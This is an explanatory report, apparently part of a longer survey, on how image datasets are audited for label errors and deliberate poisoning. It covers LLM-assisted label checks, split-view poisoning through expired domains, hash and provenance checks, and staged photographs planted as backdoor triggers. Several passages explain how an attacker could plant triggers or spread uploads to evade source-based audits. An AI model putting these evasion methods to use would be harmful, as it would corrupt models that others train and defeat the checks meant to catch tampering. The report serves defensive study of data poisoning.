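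People are still needed to check labels, even with recent AI models. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On random validation pictures, the models found 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong. They did better on pictures that eight classifiers had all got wrong, where they found 66% of the wrong labels and 83% of their rejections were correct. For now, they may be most useful for checking a list that other methods have already narrowed down.

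### Wrong captions

Web collections such as LAION-5B have captions instead of classes. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, look for captions that don't fit, such as "This is a plane from the front view" on a picture of a train. For a picture $x$ with caption $y$, their score is

$$s = d(x,y)+\beta\, s_n+\gamma\, s_m.$$

The distance $d(x,y)$, computed with CLIP, is large when the caption $y$ fits the image $x$ badly. The term $s_n$, like one of TraceGuard's measurements, compares $y$ with the captions of images similar to $x$. The term $s_m$ takes the captions most like $y$ and measures how much their images differ from $x$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the neighbours count. On three of four captioned datasets, the method ranked errors better than any other method without task-specific training.

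Comparing a picture with its neighbours can also mislead when many of those neighbours have wrong captions. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, the average gap between the scores of wrong and right captions is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of neighbours with wrong captions. With 10% of the neighbours wrong, 90% of the gap remains, but with 80% wrong, only 20% does. Scattered mistakes resemble the first case. A planted batch of pictures of tables with pencils, all captioned "chair", could resemble the second, because each picture's nearest neighbours have the same wrong caption.

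This is one reason to be careful with tests on artificial errors, which researchers often place at random. Penquitt and colleagues found that programs that did well on artificial errors performed poorly at finding real ones in datasets that mark objects with boxes.

### Ordinary errors as cover for planted ones

Relabelled poisoning usually creates a label error, so label audits can in principle find it. Clean-label poisoning and natural triggers involve no wrong labels, so an auditor could correct every label error in the dataset and still leave in the images that create the correlation, such as cats in hats or hummingbirds at feeders.

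Even when an attack uses wrong labels, a small one is hard to find among ordinary labelling errors. No one has relabelled ImageNet's whole training set by hand, and Volkov and colleagues make no claims about it. If its error rate matched the 11.1% in the validation set, about 142,000 of the 1.28 million training labels would be wrong. If an attacker planted 1,000 more, an auditor with a perfect list of errors would go through about 142 ordinary mistakes for each planted one.

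Those 1,000 labels would also raise the overall error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which matters for audits that stop once they have a good enough estimate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes how to choose which labels experts check so that they can estimate a particular score precisely with fewer checks. If that score is overall accuracy, an audit could reach its target precision without checking the planted group. The auditor would have to choose a score that depends on the group, such as the error rate for tables with pencils, which again requires knowing which images contain pencils.

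Other apparent signs of tampering can have innocent causes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the copies of a duplicated picture in ImageNet all have different labels, which suggests that the builders removed duplicates only within each class. Conflicting labels on identical files are therefore worth correcting, but they are weak evidence of deliberate tampering.

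An attack on labels is harder to detect when it resembles a common annotation error. Among the label errors that Penquitt and colleagues found in COCO, 16,219 were missing objects and only 254 were wrong classes. An attacker who deletes "traffic light" from an image's list of labels, as Chen, Lou and colleagues did in their COCO experiments, imitates the more common error. But the deletion is easier to detect than these counts suggest, because many of the missing objects were small, and a missed object often belongs to a class that annotators had already marked elsewhere in the picture. An auditor has more reason to look again if an obvious traffic light is absent from the list altogether.

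### Searches for harmful and personal content

Audits of large web collections have mostly focused on harmful or illegal content. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, largely by typing words into a search tool and looking at the results. They found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist and sexist stereotypes, some of it in response to innocuous queries. In 2023 they used a program to detect hateful language in captions from LAION-400M and from the two-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

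Both designs could have found a trigger only by luck. A search tool returns only what users search for, and few would search for tables with pencils. The language program checked captions for hateful text without examining the images, so it would not have flagged a picture captioned "chair".

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. He started with entries that LAION's own filter had rated very likely to be unsafe, rather than a random sample, and checked them with software that recognises known abuse images even after small changes. He also looked for pictures similar to the matches. This produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline. When it released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, it said it had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from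 child-protection organisations and the Stanford findings.

The 3,226 entries are about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 0.6% chance of containing one. Thiel's search succeeded because child-protection organisations already had lists of what to look for. No such list exists for triggers, and an attacker's picture of a cat in a hat would not match anything on the existing lists. "Cleaned" here means that known illegal material was removed, and removing a few thousand links from billions leaves the correlations between ordinary objects essentially unchanged.

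In 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues audited 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, for personal data. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports, driving licences and credit cards, and confirmed more than 800 CVs and cover letters. CommonPool's builders had blurred faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimated that the program had missed about 102 million faces in the full collection.

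This sample, a tenth of a percent of CommonPool, had about 12.8 million pictures, so even a pattern in one picture out of 100,000 would appear about 128 times. But the audit looked for faces and documents, and did not test whether some object appeared suspiciously often with one caption. Unlike an identity document, which is a problem even on its own, such a correlation exists only across many pictures, and none of them has to be objectionable.

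### How much a random sample can miss

Suppose, then, that an auditor does want to find unusual patterns and looks at a random sample by eye. If a share $q$ of the collection carries the pattern, the chance that a sample of $n$ pictures contains at least one example is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 pictures has only a 9.5% chance of including any with the pattern, even though a collection the size of Re-LAION-5B would contain about 55,000 of them.

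Finding one example is not enough either, because a single cat in a hat looks like a cat in a hat. The auditor has to see the pattern repeat. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one example and, as a rough standard for noticing a repetition, at least five:

| Sample size | At least one example | At least five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.4% |
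| 300,000 | 95% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 97% |

At ten seconds per picture, one person would need about 2,800 hours to check a million pictures. The auditor would also have to remember the earlier hats when later ones appeared, possibly weeks afterwards.

Auditors are much more likely to find a pattern if they know which class to check. Suppose that 50 of the 1,300 training pictures in one ImageNet class carry the pattern. A random sample of 100 pictures from that class would contain at least one example 98% of the time, and someone could check all 1,300 in under four hours and see the 50 together. A reason to suspect that class, such as a complaint about the model's errors, would therefore help more than a much larger random sample of the whole dataset.

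## Tampering with web-collected images and records of their origin

An audit examines one copy of a dataset. One copy is enough for ImageNet, because its builders distribute the pictures themselves and every intact copy is the same. LAION-5B and similar collections distribute web addresses, so two people who download the pictures from the same list a year apart can get different ones. A model could therefore be trained on pictures that the auditor never saw.

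The list pairs each address with a caption $c_i$. When the builders collected the data, the address returned the picture $x_i$. Later it returns $x_i'$, which may differ from $x_i$. Whoever controls the address chooses $x_i'$ but cannot change $c_i$, because the caption is in the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits the difference between $x_i$ and $x_i'$.

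This reverses the pencil attack by keeping the label "chair" and replacing the picture of the chair with a picture of a table with a pencil. The result is the same mismatched pair. Someone could also keep the pair correct, for example by replacing one picture of a cat with a picture of a cat in a hat.

### Pictures on expired domains

The owner of a domain name effectively rents it and loses it if they stop paying, after which anyone can register it. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if none of the lookups found it. They then calculated how much of each dataset someone could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains. The table gives eight of the datasets, and the last column converts the researchers' minimum shares into pictures:

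| Dataset | Size | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
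| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

The older datasets, which contain faces of public figures, have more expired domains, but they are so small that the same budget buys few pictures. On the day COYO-700M, a collection of captioned web pictures, was released, the $1,000 budget could already buy control of 0.1% of its pictures, because collecting them had taken nearly a year. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 pictures respectively.

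Whether poisoning 0.01% of a dataset is enough depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues planted a patch trigger in CLIP by poisoning that share of CC3M, but they could also write the captions. Wenger and colleagues poisoned 20% of their training data to turn jeans and fences into triggers. Even in PubFig, only 6.48% of the pictures are on expired domains, so buying domains would not be enough to repeat those experiments on a whole web collection. Nobody has established how small a share of poisoned pictures could make an ordinary object work as a trigger in a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

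A fixed archive avoids split-view poisoning because its files no longer depend on the original websites, but it can still capture bad content that is online when the archive is made. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots on a known schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits to 6.5% of its English articles could have entered the snapshot before volunteers reverted them, and the snapshot would have kept those edits permanently.

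### What replaced pictures did to a model

Only people who download a dataset after a domain changes hands receive the new pictures. To count them, the researchers registered six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, answering each request for a picture with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, since the conditions exclude downloads that a company spread over several internet addresses.

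The researchers then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", and paired each with an unrelated picture. For each class, they took 1,000 entries whose captions contained the class name and whose domains were for sale, and replaced their pictures with the unrelated one. A CLIP model trained on this copy assigned the unrelated picture to the intended class in 60% of cases, although the replacements for each class made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a similar test, the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, rejected harmless pictures in 90% of cases.

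Each test used ten pictures, so those rates represent six and nine successes. The true rate in the first test could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The researchers also ran all twenty attacks in one training run to save money, so the training data contained about 20,000 replaced pictures, or 0.005% of the dataset.

More importantly for physical triggers, the attack made the model misclassify one particular picture that it had seen 1,000 times. A backdoor has to work on new photographs of the trigger, with varying lighting, angles and backgrounds. The experiment shows that someone can influence a large model by changing pictures but not their captions. It doesn't show that a pencil or a hat would become a reliable trigger this way.

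A thousand identical pictures would not stand out in raw web data. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, about 12% of its entries. But many developers now remove duplicates for other reasons, and this would reduce the thousand copies to one. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe *MONET*, a collection of 103.8 million pictures for training image generators, from which they removed 5.22 million near-duplicates after an earlier pass for exact ones. This process would have removed few of a thousand different photographs of cats in hats.

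### A search for real attacks

Since the weakness had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now returned different images.

The researchers had the original files for CC3M. When they compared the content of the old and new pictures, only one domain with more than ten pictures showed possible signs of tampering. Its new owner was a domain squatter, someone who registers names hoping to resell them, and every request for a picture returned an advertisement. Comparing exact files revealed two more domains, but both original owners had briefly let their registrations lapse and had re-encoded the pictures.

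The squatter probably had no interest in machine learning, but anyone who downloaded CC3M afterwards received the same advertisement under many unrelated captions. The researchers deliberately created much the same pattern in their simulation.

LAION-400M had changed far more. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million pictures differed from the originals, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that appeared malicious.

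The 183 million figure may overstate how many pictures websites replaced. The researchers no longer had the original files, so they compared CLIP's numerical descriptions of the pictures and counted even a small difference as a change. They found 175 million changed pictures in April 2022, five months after the release, but only 8 million more in the next four months. If websites were replacing pictures at a steady rate, the second number should have been much larger. Some of the 175 million may therefore reflect differences in how people resized or processed the files.

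The search is reasonable evidence that nobody had used expired domains to tamper with LAION-400M on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence against a small attack, because a few thousand domains are roughly 0.1% of those with changes, and 1,000 pictures were enough in the simulation. The search also couldn't detect website owners who had swapped their own pictures, since their domains would not have changed hands. It ended in 2022, before the study drew attention to the method.

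### Why strict hash checks discard so much

An integrity check would stop split-view poisoning. The dataset's builders publish a cryptographic hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each picture, and the downloader keeps the new file only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i.$$

Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But the check also rejects every harmless change. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the original CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have removed the other 1.8 million, more than three in five of those still online. These had changed perhaps often because a website had resized, cropped or recompressed them.

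A failed check is also very poor evidence of an attack. If someone had spent $1,000 to gain control of 2,600 CC3M pictures and replaced them all, the replacements would make up about one in 700 of the pictures that failed.

Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M supplies, change little when a picture is resized or compressed. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a replacement whose perceptual hash matches the original's. Aubin and colleagues explain that the usual way of computing these hashes keeps only the coarsest variations in a picture. Adding a small physical trigger, such as a pencil on a table, could therefore leave the hash nearly the same even without a specially designed replacement.

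Adoption has been uneven. After the researchers contacted the builders, CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began publishing cryptographic hashes of their images. LAION-5B's earlier hashes covered only addresses and captions, so they would reveal a changed caption but not a changed image. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. LAION-400M's hashes are also optional because, the researchers write, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

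Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub have had hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes. The more recent *CHICO* (2026), a collection of pictures from European museums and archives, provides addresses with checksums, which serve the same purpose.

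A hash also shows only that an image matches the file from which the hash was computed. If the builders of a dataset add hashes a year or two after collecting it, they compute them from whatever the websites return on that later date, so a picture that someone replaced before then will pass every later check. This limitation applies to LAION-400M, whose original files Carlini and colleagues did not have.

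### Newer counts and deliberate poisoning

Recent work confirms that addresses in such collections keep failing. In October 2026, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* reported on a download from DataComp, another large collection of captioned web pictures. Of about 371 million addresses, 76.1% returned a file. Only 39.6% gave a usable picture, but most of the other files were rejected because the pictures were smaller than the researchers wanted.

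*Theia* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs. Some addresses no longer worked and others returned error pages disguised as pictures, so the researchers kept trying addresses until they had 100,000 intact files. They counted a file as intact if the download finished and the file was a valid picture. A replacement picture would meet that standard, as would the advertisements in CC3M.

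These figures are for pictures that have disappeared rather than changed, so they don't update Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how much an attacker could control. A dead address also doesn't necessarily mean that the domain has expired, since websites often delete pages.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a deliberate attempt to contaminate training data. After the release of Stable Diffusion, users of ArtStation, a site where artists show their work, protested by uploading pictures reading "NoAI" to taint the data for future image generators. The protesters acted openly, and the account gives no evidence that a model learned anything from the pictures.

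*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that serve useless or deliberately wrong material to AI companies' web crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION took its addresses, stored 564 different documents from three such sources. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers also found one page from another tool in FineWeb, a published text collection for training language models.

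This is a confirmed case of deliberate poison reaching a public web archive, but the poison was text and code, not images. The tools' own developers ran all three sources, and they aimed to waste crawlers' time or make models worse, not to plant a hidden trigger. On the forums that Zhang and colleagues studied, people discussed text tools far less often than image tools such as Nightshade, which alters pictures to disrupt image generators. The study did not measure whether such pictures have reached a training dataset. Experiments support the possibility of planting a physical trigger in a public image collection, but no one has documented a case.

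### Testing origin records on a staged photograph

An attacker can plant images before a dataset is collected instead of replacing them after its release. In the staged version of the cats in hats, someone puts the forty photographs online, all captioned "cat", for the builders to collect. The hats were really in the scene, the captions are correct and nobody edits the files afterwards. The integrity check passes because each file already contained a hat when it was first recorded.

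Dataset documentation gives more context, usually in a datasheet, where the builders answer standard questions about the dataset's purpose, sources, processing and upkeep. Aubin and colleagues' datasheet for MONET is unusually full. It lists nine sources, with the licence and number of pictures for each, and states that the team downloaded the older collections between 2022 and 2025. The dataset also includes the pictures themselves, so later changes on the web can't affect it.

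Pictures in MONET have individual records of their source and licence, and 86.7% have their original web address. The share without an address is almost exactly the share of computer-generated pictures, 13.8 million out of 103.8 million, which probably explains most of the gap. For the staged cats, the record would give a genuine address and licence, which would help someone find the photographer but wouldn't reveal why the cat was wearing a hat.

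Researchers outside the organisations that build datasets have also tried to reconstruct missing records. The Data Provenance Initiative, led by Shayne Longpre, traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, and a 2024 study extended the work to speech and video. Those audits did not cover collections of still photographs. They also record the history of whole datasets, so a similar audit of images would not identify forty pictures from one person.

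Content credentials are cryptographically signed records for individual files. They can state which device took a picture, who published it and what edits they made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the technical standard and published its first version in January 2022. Some cameras from Leica, Sony and Nikon can attach credentials, as can Google's Pixel 10 phone.

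This would help against Khaddaj and colleagues' pasted hats, because an editing program would either record the change or leave the picture without a valid signature from the camera. But the staged photograph's credential would correctly record that a camera took it and that nobody altered it, so a rule that favoured pictures with credentials would favour the attacker's picture.

Few training pictures have provenance credentials that could be checked. Almost all the photographs in ImageNet, Open Images and LAION-5B were taken before cameras and phones offered credentials. Developers also tend to resize and re-encode pictures for training, which breaks the link between the credential and the file unless they sign the new version.

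In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published non-binding joint advice on several of these records. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that builders attach hashes to all raw data and periodically download the pictures again to look for changes, and that users discard files that fail the hash check. It also recommends content credentials, but quotes a warning that they don't show whether content is "true".

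One of the agencies' recommendations, that organisations keep a signed, append-only record of every change to the data, would work well against relabelling. People can add entries to such a record but not erase them, so if someone changed "table" to "chair" on 625 pictures, it would show which account had done it and when. But it would contain nothing about the staged cats, because their labels never changed.

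The agencies also suggest that users of web-crawled data could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This rule would exclude the forty cats if they were all on one site, but it would also exclude most ordinary family photographs. The builders of Open Images did the opposite and removed pictures that appeared elsewhere on the internet. Following the agencies' advice strictly would produce a safer dataset, but one with many stock photographs and few of the cluttered scenes that models need to learn from.

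The agencies' advice could also mislead people about backdoors. They write that slow changes in a model's performance suggest that the world has drifted from the training data, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. That may be true of crude poisoning, but a backdoor leaves performance on ordinary pictures roughly unchanged, so there may be no change to notice until someone uses the trigger.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and, for material they collected from the web, list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

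An outsider could learn from such a summary that a model's developer had used LAION-5B or collected pictures from Flickr. The summary would not list individual pictures, and the attacker's personal website would be far too small to appear. The duty also doesn't cover a specialised image classifier, such as one that only recognises animals.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, go further by requiring developers to document where their data came from and, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning. These rules do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Even once they apply, a developer could correctly document the origin of all forty cat pictures and still train on them.

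None of these records can identify the staged photograph as an attack, because they describe what happened to a file or a label, and nothing unusual happened to either. The attacker differs from a cat owner only in the purpose of taking the photograph, and Khaddaj and colleagues' argument implies that the same picture is compatible with either purpose.

### Tracing a correlation to its source

Origin records are more useful for a group of pictures than for any one of them. An auditor who has noticed the hats can ask how many different people supplied them. If $a$ pictures contain the hat and $a_s$ of these come from source $s$, the chance that two random draws from the group (allowing the same picture twice) come from the same source is

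$$C = \sum_s \left(\frac{a_s}{a}\right)^2.$$

If one account uploaded 36 of the 40 pictures and four other people uploaded one each, $C$ is about 0.81. If 40 people uploaded one each, it is 0.025. The auditor can compare $C$ with its value for cat pictures in general. A correlation that depends almost entirely on one account, domain or week is easy to remove with little loss of data. If the account had uploaded 45 of the 1,300 cat pictures, deleting all 45 would remove 3.5% of the class and leave four pictures with hats.

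The auditor can delete the images without deciding whether the uploader was an attacker, which could not be determined from the individual records. One enthusiast who likes dressing up cats would produce the same figure, and in either case it is better for the model not to depend on one person's photos. It would be unfair to treat the deletion as proof of wrongdoing.

Developers already remove data by origin for other reasons. Aubin and colleagues deleted 2.42 million pictures from MONET that came from blocked domains, mostly to avoid material from stock-photo companies. The same step could remove everything from a domain that turned out to be malicious, if the dataset had kept the images' web addresses.

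Records of origin can also reveal material that inspecting content would miss. Poison Fountain generates a new document for each request, so Zhang and colleagues could not find its output by searching for known files. Instead, they identified it using Common Crawl's records of the address that supplied each document. They suggest that developers watch for public announcements of such sources, since forum users had disclosed all three that they found in the archive.

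Combining hashes with domain registration dates may filter out split-view poisoning better than strict hashing alone. A downloader could reject a changed picture only if someone had re-registered its domain since the dataset's release. Strict hashing would reject 1.8 million pictures in CC3M. Carlini and colleagues used both checks to search CC3M for attacks, not to filter it, and flagged just three domains with more than ten pictures. Only one of these, held by a squatter, really had a new owner. The combined filter would miss an attacker who broke into a website or had owned it all along, but it would keep nearly all the pictures that websites had merely resized.

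How precisely an auditor can trace a correlation to its source depends on what the dataset's builders recorded. Open Images records the name of each photograph's author, while LAION-5B records only the image's web address, which often identifies a hosting service with millions of users. Blocking the whole service because of one user would remove far too many other users' images.

A website's content does not always come from its owner either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. The paper deals with text that strangers add to other people's websites, but sites that let visitors upload pictures have the same problem.

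An attacker who knows about such checks can spread the forty photographs over forty accounts and several months, which would make $C$ look ordinary. This takes more work than uploading them in an afternoon, and mistakes such as reusing a camera or background could still connect the accounts.

Origin records help least with natural triggers. ImageNet's pictures of hummingbird feeders most likely came from many unrelated photographers, so there is no single account or domain to remove. A developer has to change the mix of pictures instead, for instance by adding pictures of feeders without birds and hummingbirds without feeders.
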